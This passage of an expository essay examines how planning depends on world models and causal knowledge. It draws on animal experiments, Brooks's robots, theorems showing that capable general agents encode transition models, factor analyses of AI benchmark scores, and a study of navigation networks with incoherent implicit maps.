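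If an engineer gave the flood model a goal and a routine for comparing gate settings, it could plan one step ahead. Longer plans would also require some way to ignore nearly all the possible sequences of settings, because three choices each hour give about 3.5 billion sequences over 20 hours. But the first two premises imply that planning requires a world model.

*World models and causal reasoning.* A system could hold a world model without doing any causal reasoning. A printed table of what each gate setting does to the river, for example, contains causal information but does no reasoning. Causal reasoning requires information about what a change would lead to, but the change needn't be anyone's action. An astronomer can work out that the Moon's pull on the tides would be an eighth as strong if it were twice as far away, although nobody can move the Moon. She has a causal model, but it isn't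 a world model as defined here because that definition covers only the results of actions.

Such cases are awkward for philosophers who tie causation to human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes theories that treat causes as ways of manipulating effects, and the difficulties those theories face. Pearl's notation avoids the problem of the Moon because do(X = x) only replaces part of a model with a fixed value, and doesn't require anyone to be able to fix that value in reality.

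*Causal reasoning and planning.* A small child may know that pulling the plug will turn off the lamp but be unable to plan an afternoon, so causal knowledge can exist without the ability to make long plans. If the third premise is right, planning is impossible without some causal knowledge.

Planning requires a world model and some causal knowledge, but neither requires planning, so the dependence runs mainly one way. This is weaker than interdependence, where each capacity would need the others. It also suggests building the world model and causal knowledge first, then the capacity to plan.

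These abilities may depend on one another more when an agent is acquiring them. Pearl points out that nobody can infer the effects of interventions from passive observation alone, however much data they have, and that children learn these effects by playing with things. A baby who bangs a spoon at random is intervening without a plan. But someone who can plan can design a good experiment, learn more from it, and then plan better.

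### Rats that took a short cut

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an animal has used a world model. In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout route. They then blocked the route and offered the rats many new paths in different directions. As the radio station WVAS (2013) explains, rats that had only learned which movements brought rewards should have chosen path 9 or 10, next to the old route. The most popular choice was path 6, which pointed towards the food, but only about a third of the rats took it.

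An earlier experiment by Tolman and Charles Honzik was closer to the example of the walker and the closed bridge. Their rats knew three routes to food, and the two shorter ones shared a final stretch. When the rats met a barrier on that stretch, most of them went back and took the longest route without first trying the second shortest. They behaved as if they knew that one barrier closed both shorter routes.

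Tolman wrote of "cognitive maps", but the short-cut experiment is weak evidence for a map in the rat's head. Other researchers later repeated it without visual cues, and the rats again tended to choose paths on the side where the food was. The tendency disappeared when the training route had equal numbers of left and right turns and ended with a left turn, so the rats may have learned to favour right turns. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that psychologists and philosophers have misread Tolman by treating his article as an early theory of inner representations.

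Even a rat that tracked only the direction of the food would have a small world model in the broad sense, since it could predict which paths would bring it closer. That would be enough to let it take a short cut, so taking one isn't evidence of planning over many steps.

### Habits that succeed without planning

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues tried to separate planning from habit in people. In their two-step task, a player first picks left or right. Left leads to a yellow screen 70% of the time and a green screen otherwise, and right does the reverse. Each screen offers two options, and each option's chance of paying money drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

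Suppose a player picks left, lands on green against the odds, and wins. A habit learner, which psychologists call model-free, repeats whatever came before a reward, so it picks left again. A planner uses the fact that right leads to green more often. If the best option on the green screen now pays off 70% of the time and the best on yellow 40%, the chances of winning are:

- left: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49
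- right: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61

People's choices showed both influences. Neuroscientists had associated activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, with habit learning, but Daw and colleagues found signs of both influences there too, in about the same proportions as in the choices. This makes a clean division between two neural systems less likely, although according to *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, the prevailing view is still that two distinct systems are responsible.

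Later work made behaviour on the two-stage task harder to interpret. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed by simulation that model-free strategies can look like planning under some conditions. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) found that small changes to the task can make a purely model-free agent produce the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of planning. Researchers therefore need to simulate each version of the task before using it to identify planning.

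*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which planners did no better than habit learners on the original version of the task. One reason is that making the better first choice raises the chance of reward by only 0.4 times the difference between the best options on the two screens. If those options are rewarded 55% and 50% of the time, a perfect planner gains two percentage points from choosing correctly. Success alone is therefore poor evidence of planning. But none of these results describes a planner without a world model, because the planner in this task differs from the habit learner by using the 70% and 30% probabilities.

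### Brooks's robots

In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots could behave intelligently without a central model of the world, because they could keep looking at the world itself. He built them in layers, each of which linked sensors directly to action. The lowest layer kept a robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places.

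Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected drinks cans from people's offices. One set of routines steered it up to a can and stopped the wheels. The arm started to reach whenever the wheels stopped turning, without any message from those routines that a can was there.

Brooks's view is the opposite of LeCun's. Herbert is a good counterexample to the claim that all purposeful behaviour needs prediction, but not to the three premises, because it did not plan. Its designers had done the planning for it, using their own knowledge of what wheels, arms and cans do.

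Looking at the world also works only when what matters is in view. The woman at the closed footbridge can't see the gate at the weir, and even if she could, she wouldn't see that it locks at dusk. She has to know that already. Recent theorems set limits on how well an agent can pursue many distant goals without a world model, though Brooks expected further layers to take robots well beyond collecting cans.

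Brooks also rejected lists of parts like Hassabis's, but for a different reason from LeCun's. He thought engineers should add abilities one at a time, each one a complete activity, such as avoiding obstacles, rather than a faculty, such as planning or perception.

### Constantin's argument about agency

In 2023 the writer Sarah Constantin used premises like the three above to argue that machines with real agency were probably more than ten years away. She wrote that an agent needs a world model and causal reasoning to work out how to reach its goal. It must also be able to keep that goal when its way of representing the world changes. A chess engine trained on one notation generally can't use its knowledge in another. She doubted that mainstream AI research at the time would produce these abilities.

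Constantin described the reasoning that agents need as counterfactual, but most of it is what Pearl calls intervention. An agent can ask "what if I do this?" without asking "what if I had done that?", so her argument requires less than she claimed.

Some readers argued that people can use causal knowledge without understanding the concept of a cause, just as they can catch a ball without being able to solve the equations for its path. Hardly anyone wonders whether swaying trees cause the wind. These readers were replying to others who doubted that even people have a natural grasp of causes, citing a baseball player who wore odd socks to every game because he had once played well in them. The reply is the better argument, because the player was wrong about one cause and still had to know what his bat would do to the ball.

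A more serious reply was that machines can get the knowledge they need by acting. A program that plays video games can learn from the effects of its moves, and a language model that acts in the world can learn from the results of its actions. This is consistent with Pearl's theory. He wrote in 2018 that no learning machine in operation could answer questions about new interventions, but he also said that AI planners learn about interventions by carrying out their actions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives a simpler example of learning at the second level, the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner tries several options to find out which gives the highest reward.

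Text can also provide such knowledge. A report of a clinical trial describes what happened when researchers intervened, so its readers learn about an intervention without performing one. Zhu notes that the text used to train language models is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences. A system trained only on text therefore has evidence about interventions that someone who has only watched barometers lacks, though it depends on other people having done the experiments.

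Another reply was that a language model might learn only the contexts in which people talk about causes, and so answer causal questions correctly without representing causes internally. If its answers were also reliably correct for changes that nobody had written about, it would have the capacity for causal reasoning as defined here, however it represented its knowledge. If it failed on new changes, it would only be repeating other people's conclusions.

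These replies weaken Constantin's forecast more than her account of agency. They suggest ways for machines to acquire causal knowledge, which matter only if agents need it.

### Models and search procedures that engineers build separately

Engineers build world models and planning procedures separately, which is an obvious objection to the claim that the two are inseparable. DeepMind's program MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and video games without being given the rules, has a learned model that predicts the results of moves and a search procedure that uses the model to look ahead.

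In satellite navigation, the map and the route-finding program are separate files, and either can be replaced. A driver can still read the map if the program is deleted, but the program can't plan any route without a map, even though it is intact. So the program is a separate part, but the capacity to plan routes isn't, because it requires both files.

In MuZero, the model and the search depend on each other. The model learns from games played with the help of the search, and it predicts only what the search uses, such as rewards and promising moves, rather than the whole board or screen. An engineer can write the code for each separately, but the model would have learned something different if a different procedure had chosen the moves.

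The objection is stronger when it concerns improvement. Hassabis asked for improved planning, and an engineer can improve a search procedure without changing the model. How much this helps depends on the model's accuracy, and beyond a certain point better search gains little without better prediction. If each predicted step has an independent 95% chance of being right, a 20-step prediction has a 36% chance of being right throughout. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. An agent can correct some of these errors by replanning after each step, but not if an early step is irreversible.

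Nor does building everything as one system show that there is only one capacity. Zhu describes systems that learn actions and observations together. If h is the history so far, a the next action and o the next observation, then

P(a, o | h) = P(a | h) × P(o | h, a).

The first factor on the right is the agent's policy, and the second is a model of what follows from its actions. A single network can learn both, but either factor could change while the other stayed the same. For example, two drivers with the same knowledge of the roads can choose different routes. If the network learned by watching people act, the second factor has the same weakness as the drug records, because it describes what follows when those people choose an action, which may differ from what would follow if the network chose it.

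## Proofs that capable agents must carry a model of their world

The argument in three premises applies only to agents that plan. Herbert collected cans without planning, and the premises don't rule out a similar machine succeeding at thousands of other jobs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) does set a limit, and it assumes nothing about how an agent works inside. It proves that if an agent succeeds often enough at enough multi-step goals, an observer can work out from its choices how its world responds to its actions.

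The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, supposedly established a similar result, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller always responds to the same state in the same way. A controller that did the same thing in every state would count as a model under the theorem, even though an observer could learn nothing about the system from its behaviour.

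### Environments, goals and failure rates

In the theorem, an environment consists of states, actions and the probability P_ss′(a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ at the next step. This is the engineers' world model, P(s′ | s, a), in different notation. There are finitely many states and at least two actions. The probabilities never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

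The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine these in a sequence. "Clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger" has three sub-goals, so its depth is 3. Goals can also offer alternatives. A maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or by finding an engineer.

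The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes the agent meets this standard for every goal up to some depth n, though the proof uses only a small set of those goals.

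### Bets on a sticking door

The goals in the proof work like bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of a robot's pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure tells the robot to push the door ten times, returning to it after each push. The robot can either turn left at the start and succeed if the door opens at most r times, or turn right and succeed if it opens more than r times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens. It has unlimited time and can always get back to the door, so nothing else need go wrong. Only the first turn matters:

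| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

The best possible robot switches from right to left at r = 7, so the observer can infer that the door's chance of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch at r = 70, and the range would be about one percentage point wide. By asking similar questions about every state, action and result, the observer can estimate all the transition probabilities.

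A robot with a failure rate of 10% must switch at the same point, because even in the closest choice the worse bet has less than 90% of the better one's chance of success. With a failure rate of 50%, the robot may turn either way at r = 6 and r = 7, where the worse bet has more than half the chance of the better one. It still has to choose correctly at r = 5 and r = 8, so its choices show that the switch lies between those values, though not exactly where.

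### The error bound

If P is the true probability and P̂ is the observer's estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with P = 0.5, this gives:

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

The first guarantee is worthless, since a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. The restatement of the proof in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes the others easier to understand. A bet on N pushes has depth 2N + 1, because the first turn is one sub-goal and each push adds two, one for pushing the door and one for the result. Depth 51 therefore means 25 pushes. For a perfect agent, the bound is √(P(1 − P)/25), which is how much the share of heads typically varies in 25 tosses of a coin that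 lands heads with probability P.

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. At depth 501, an agent with a 90% failure rate gives the same guarantee, 0.10, as a perfect agent at depth 51. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent that usually fails at long tasks must have learned an accurate model if it maintains some fixed fraction of the best possible success rate.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the bound limits a perfect agent's error at depth 51 to 0.006, six times the probability itself. Such an agent need not be able to distinguish a rare event from an impossible one.

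### Agents that escape the theorem

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need to know how likely each outcome is. Suppose a robot wants to get through a door in its next step, and one door opens 70% of the time and the other 20%. It should try the first door, and it should do the same if the figures are 99% and 98%. Its choice reveals which door is better but not how often either opens. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, even if an agent chooses perfectly for every immediate goal, its policy gives no useful bound on any single transition probability.

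An agent that knows which door is better still knows something about what its actions cause. So the result describes only agents that can manage with a ranking, not agents that know nothing about causes. A ranking is no longer enough when a goal requires the same action many times, because the agent has to compare its chance of repeated success with some other course of action.

The theorem also need not apply to an agent with only one goal, however many steps that goal takes, because the observer needs to see how the agent's choices change when its goal changes. Herbert had only one job, so it is not a counterexample. The theorem is harder to reconcile with Brooks's larger hope that machines could become generally capable without learning how their world works.

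### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and those trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth tested. The failure rate in the theorem was therefore 100%, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents.

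The method worked anyway. The average error in the recovered probabilities was low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. This success matters because a theorem that required agents to be competent at everything would apply to almost no real ones. However, the environment was tiny, with only 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to recover, many of them zero.

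### Keeping up with a changing environment

An earlier theorem, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), considers an agent with one fixed task in a changing environment, whereas the theorem about goals varies the goals in a fixed environment. The environment changes through interventions, such as forcing a variable to a value or shifting it by a fixed amount. Some changes are mixtures, in which chance decides which intervention takes place. The agent's regret is the difference between its expected payoff and the best possible expected payoff.

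If an agent has no regret after any of these changes, its policies determine the causal links among the variables that affect its payoff, and the probability of each effect. If its regret is small, they determine an approximate causal model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links. The theorem has exceptions that require exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how much the payoff varies without changing its average.

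Suppose an agent guesses whether a dog is barking and gets a payoff of 1 for a correct guess. The dog is quiet 70% of the time when the gate is shut and barks 90% of the time when the gate is open. (The numbers come from a worked example in Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*.) An experimenter announces that with probability q he will shut the gate and leave the dog alone, and that otherwise he will make the dog bark.

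Guessing "quiet" is right with probability 0.7q, and guessing "barking" is right with probability 1 − 0.7q. These are equal at q = 5/7, so a perfect guesser switches there. An observer who sees the switch can calculate 1/(2 × 5/7) = 0.7. The observer can find the 90% from a second experiment with the gate held open.

The dog barks more when someone sets the gate open than when someone sets it shut, so the gate affects the dog. If the dog's barking led its owner to open the gate instead, the chance of barking would be the same in both experiments. Ordinary records of gates and barking could look identical in these two cases. A guesser that does well in both experiments must distinguish a gate that affects barking from barking that affects the gate.

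### Two theorems for different settings

Richens and Everitt assume throughout that a decision may affect the payoff directly, but not by changing the part of the environment on which the payoff depends. This assumption fits forecasting and classifying images, where a guess about a dog, for example, has no effect on the dog. It excludes the walker's detour, a game of chess and nearly everything a robot does.

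| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | the environment | the goal |
| Can decisions affect the environment? | no | yes |
| What the agent's behaviour reveals | causal links among the variables behind its payoff | the effects of its own actions |

The difference in the last row is larger than it looks. Suppose a farm manager checks every hour whether the pump is running and whether the tank is full. To plan, she needs only the probability of each combination an hour after each of her possible orders. Those probabilities almost always fit two explanations, that a running pump fills the tank or that a full tank triggers the pump. She can achieve any goal without knowing which is true, but if lightning destroys the pump, she needs to know. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting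 to new goals.

Even combined, the theorems therefore do not imply that every agent with many distant goals knows the causal structure of its world beyond the effects of its own actions.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove the most obvious limitation of the 2024 theorem, its assumption that an agent's decisions don't affect its environment. They prove that an agent that adapts to changes must still have learned a causal model without this assumption, and they apply the result to sequences of decisions made with incomplete information.

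Their earlier workshop paper, the source of the numbers for the dog, relies on strong assumptions. The agent must choose the best policy after every change. The observer must know which variables exist, how they determine the payoff, and how the decision changes the variables it directly affects. In one example, an AI controls a sprinkler and is rewarded for keeping the grass wet without wasting water. An observer who already knows how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass can recover how likely rain is in each month. This version therefore assumes the observer already knows the effects of the agent's own action, which the theorem about goals recovers.

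*Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) treats perfect agents and agents of limited ability separately, and notes that how much of the causal model an observer can recover depends on the assumptions made.

### Agents that choose at random

An agent that chooses its first turn by tossing a coin wins each door bet half the time. No agent can win more than 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate relative to the best agent is at most 50%. But its behaviour gives no information about the door, so any extension of the theorem to agents that choose randomly must exclude the coin-tosser.

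Cifuentes does so by requiring a failure rate below 50%. The guarantee is also weaker. For P = 0.5 at depth 51, the error bound is 0.18 for a perfect agent, compared with 0.10 in the original theorem, and 0.28 at a failure rate of 40%, compared with 0.13. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for the original kind of agent. By comparison, a bet on ten pushes has 1,024 alternatives, one for each possible series of results.

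Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows the agent to choose at random, and limits only its average failure rate over the test goals. The average is informative because some bets are lopsided. If one side of a bet has an 85% chance of winning, an agent with a 4% failure rate can choose the less likely side at most 5% of the time. If the chance is 52%, it can choose the less likely side about half the time.

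Nayebi's guarantee supports what Richens and colleagues found in their experiment, where agents did well on average despite failing completely at some goals. As goals get deeper, the original bound shrinks towards zero, but Nayebi's bound on the average error never falls below the average failure rate.

Nayebi also proves that even a perfect record on these goals does not in general reveal counterfactuals, which planning doesn't require.

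### Hidden states and memory

Real agents rarely see everything that matters. Nayebi points out that two worlds with different hidden workings can look the same on every goal up to a given depth, so an observer cannot tell from an agent's success at those goals which world it is in. Cifuentes extends the recovery theorem to agents with a partial view, but acknowledges that if all states look alike, even the best policies need not reveal the transition probabilities.

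Success does require memory. Nayebi proves that an agent with low regret must keep apart histories that call for clearly different predictions, as long as its goals test the difference. For example, a doctor who sees two patients with the same rash must remember which one has just been abroad if that changes how they are likely to respond to treatment.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) drops another assumption of the earlier theorems, that the agent knows which environment it is in or what has changed, so the agent has to find out. It proves that if two environments require different actions at a point that looks the same in both, the agent's memory at that point must differ between them.

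Suppose a courier always passes the same junction. On some days the left road is flooded and on others the right, and the only clue is a sign several streets back. A wrong turn delays him by ten minutes. If he loses no more than one minute on average on either kind of day, the theorem implies (ignoring the discount it applies to later losses) that anyone who could read his memory at the junction could tell which road was flooded at least 90% of the time.

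Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a single remembered fact is far from a world model. Their second theorem shows how to recover the local transition probabilities from memory, but it assumes much of this conclusion. The memory must already be good enough to predict the value of each action for a set of special goals, and those values are themselves predictions about the next state.

### World models in pieces

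Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that any imperfect agent could keep to one failure rate across all goals. They prove that an imperfect agent without memory can't do so when goals can be of unlimited depth, because for any failure rate below 100%, the agent will exceed it on some deep enough goal. For example, if an agent is 10% less likely than the best agent to complete each of the 22 steps a goal requires, it will achieve that goal less than a tenth as often.

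The two results are consistent because the proof covers only agents that choose based on the current state and goal, and the theorem about goals needs its failure rate to hold only up to a fixed depth. But Lu and colleagues weaken the conclusion about agents that usually fail at long tasks. Such an agent would have an arbitrarily accurate model if it kept its failure rate fixed at every depth, but few imperfect agents could do that.

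They propose judging an agent one transition at a time. Someone who buys clothes on a website has to log in, choose the right size and submit the form, and can be wrong about every other page. For each transition on which an agent does well, Lu and colleagues guarantee that

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.5 and n = 51, this bound is 0.01 for perfect performance and 0.04 at a failure rate of 10%, compared with 0.10 and 0.11 for the original bound. However, the certification procedure takes the true probability of a transition as an input and checks the agent's choices against it, so it can't discover a probability that the tester doesn't already know.

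If these results are right, an agent can have a partial world model, accurate in some places and badly wrong in others. Competence at a given set of goals requires the model to be accurate only where those goals depend on it.

### Are the test goals disguised questions?

The door bets are odd goals, since no one would normally want a robot to push a door ten times and have it open at most six times. A sceptic could say the theorem shows only that an agent must know probabilities to answer questions about them correctly.

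This has some merit, because cooking, driving and running errands don't test how often every action leads to every possible result. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. An agent could therefore be competent at most things people care about and still leave large gaps in an observer's estimates.

But many ordinary choices are bets too. When the maintenance robot looks for an engineer instead of attempting a repair, it is in effect betting that the repair is less likely to work. If the robot is competent, an observer learns something about the two probabilities. One choice reveals little, but thousands of good choices in varied circumstances greatly limit how wrong the robot could be about its world. The theorem is best read as the limiting case of this inference.

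### Recoverable information and used representations

An observer can sometimes recover information from an agent's behaviour even though the agent does not store that information separately or use it. For example, a robot could make the door bets by following a printed card with eleven rows, one for each r from 0 to 10. The first seven rows read "right" and the last four read "left". An observer can infer from the card that the door opens between 65% and 74% of the time. No row records that figure, and the robot never calculates with it, though whoever printed the card presumably did.

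Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They claim to have shown that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), has "need" where the later version has "contain". Both words can mislead, because "contain" suggests that the model is a component of the agent and "need" suggests that the agent relies on the model.

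Under the broad definition of a world model, even the robot with the card arguably has a very small one, since the card lets it bet correctly on what will happen when it pushes the door. Its ability to predict is real but consists only of its choices. It has no model that it could apply to a new purpose, such as deciding whether to prop the door open. A card that covered every goal up to a useful depth would be impossibly long, which is a good reason to expect capable agents to hold the information more compactly. That expectation rests on the limits of storage, and the theorem does not prove it.

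To find out whether an agent uses a representation, researchers have to look inside the agent, change the representation and see whether the agent's choices change to match, as some have done with trained networks. The theorem is a reason to look, because a network's policy depends on its internal activity. If the transition probabilities can be recovered from the policy, that activity must carry the information in some form.

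### From competence to model and not back

An agent can have an excellent model of its world and still fail. Richens and colleagues mention agents that learn how their world works but make planning mistakes, and the flood model has no goals.

Richens and Everitt also prove a kind of converse. An accurate causal model is enough to identify the best policy for any payoff after any intervention, and a nearly accurate model is enough to identify a nearly best one. The policy follows from the model as the best move in chess follows from the rules, but the agent still has to work it out, and in a large environment that may take more computation than any agent can do.

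The dependence is one-way, as it was for planning and world models. Broad competence at goals with many steps requires information about the effects of actions, so an engineer can't build the competence first and add the information later. The engineer may not have to build a model as a separate part, though, because training the agent to act may be enough to produce one.

None of this bears on whether general intelligence is a single property. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the method for recovering an agent's goals depends only on what the agent does, not on how it works inside. Nayebi's one result about internal organisation is that when an agent's tasks fall into separate blocks, low regret requires the information it holds to be modular too. How modular a capable agent's knowledge is may therefore depend on how separable its tasks are.

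## Whether abilities rise and fall together in AI systems

The theorems about agents and world models apply to any system that meets their conditions, but few real systems do. Researchers have looked for links between the abilities of AI models in two ways. Some compare many models to see whether those that do well at one task also do well at others. Others study a single model to see whether it can have one ability while lacking another that seems to go with it.

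### Common factors in benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models. Researchers can look for a common factor in benchmark scores, as psychologists do in test scores, by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls this analogy mathematical rather than cognitive, which is right because the calculation is the same whatever produced the scores.

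*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, but one factor was not enough to explain them. The analysis produced three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together these explained 82% of the variance, though the statistical fit was poor. The reasoning factor looks especially fragile because nearly four-fifths of its variance comes from two closely related OpenAI models, which scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it, while no other model scored above 1.1.

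Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face, many of them slight variants of one another, and cut the list to 591. Scores on twelve tests of mathematics, reading, knowledge and common sense had an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with the 40–50% they cite for people.

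They also expected four narrower abilities, in line with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, but found only one, a blend of reading and knowledge. The tests were less varied than those in a human battery. None covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and some nearly duplicated each other. For example, scores for knowledge of law and ethics correlated at 0.99 with scores for knowledge of miscellaneous facts.

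Later studies also found a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and interpreted it partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that one dimension dominates the scores on 39 benchmarks. Much of the remaining variation distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, a surprisingly small gap.

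Two further studies investigated what the common factor is. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used 4,395 models and 19 sets of reasoning and language puzzles. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five of its main benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
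|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82%, by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance that the tests share |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. Kearns's figure excludes the variance specific to each test. Krakauer's comes from principal component analysis, which gives higher figures when there are few tests. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. With r = 0.5, that is 60% for five tests and 52.5% for twenty. Even so, AI models clearly differ along one main dimension, and more so than people do on most test batteries.

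### Why models could share a factor without sharing an ability

Abilities can correlate because they share a cause. One such cause in AI models is that companies spend money to make each new model better than the last at many things at once.

Suppose ten models from 2023 average 40% on both a law test and an arithmetic test, and ten models from 2025 average 80% on both. Within each year, the two scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. Across all twenty models, the scores correlate at 0.8 because the newer models do better on both tests. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* makes the same point about real data, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

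Krakauer tested this explanation by removing the part of each score that the model's release date predicts. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so progress over time inflates the common factor but doesn't produce most of it.

Model size is another possible explanation. Ilić and Gignac found that the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model's network, explained about a quarter of the variance in general ability. Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for size, but his results support a weaker conclusion. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48. When he added size to his statistical model and also transformed the scores to allow for floors and ceilings, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But transforming the scores alone gave almost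 the same split, so adding size did not cause it.

Differences in the amount and quality of training data probably matter too, though text that every model has learned from can't explain why some models do better than others. A larger collection of text will usually contain more law, more history and more arithmetic, so a model trained on it could improve at all three without using any ability common to them.

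Krakauer also argues that the common factor is weakening as companies specialise. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. He attributes the drop to real differences in how companies built the later models. However, the average score also rose from 59% in the first group to 80% in the second. As models approach full marks on a test, their scores have less room to differ, and that alone can weaken correlations. His figure of 64% for the most recent group comes from only four models, and he acknowledges that he can't confirm a second factor statistically.

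His evidence of trade-offs between abilities is weaker still. After subtracting the common factor from the scores, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and inferred that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But his five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so once he subtracts it, each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that add up to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, even without trade-offs. The arithmetic doesn't determine which pairs stay positive, and here the pairs make sense. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with writing code.

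Comparing a model before and after further training gets closer to an intervention. Burnell and colleagues' data include several versions of GPT-3 with and without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests instead of merely continuing a text. These are the scores of the smallest model, where zero is the average for all 29:

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | −0.51 | −4.00 |
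| Comprehension | −2.22 | −2.02 |
| Reasoning | −0.57 | −0.54 |

Language modelling performance fell sharply, while the other two hardly changed. This looks like a dissociation, and a table of correlations would not show it. But the drop may reflect a change in what the model tends to do rather than in what it can do, since tuning teaches a model to stop predicting ordinary text.

### Good directions from an impossible map

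Studies of single models can test the link between acting well and having a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the kind used in language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, without giving them a map. The networks almost always gave legal turns and found routes between pairs of places that had not appeared together in training, so they appeared to have learned the city's layout.

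The researchers then reconstructed the street map that a network's directions implied. The map included streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets. They also used a simpler test of coherence. If two series of turns end at the same corner with the same destination ahead, the same directions should be possible from there. The networks often treated two such series as if they led to different places.

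The faults mattered when the researchers overrode some of a network's turns and made it continue from wherever it ended up. For a network trained on the shortest routes, overriding about 1% of turns cut the success rate from nearly 100% to roughly two-thirds. Networks trained on random routes were affected much less, presumably because they had learned about more than the best streets, though the map reconstructed from one of them was still incoherent.

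This result is consistent with the theorem that an agent with enough competence at multi-step goals must have an accurate model, because the theorem requires the agent to succeed at a much wider range of goals than getting from one address to another undisturbed. The taxi network fits the idea of a world model in pieces, accurate along the routes it uses and wrong elsewhere. The woman at the closed footbridge couldn't rely on a map like that, since she needs to know about paths she doesn't normally take.

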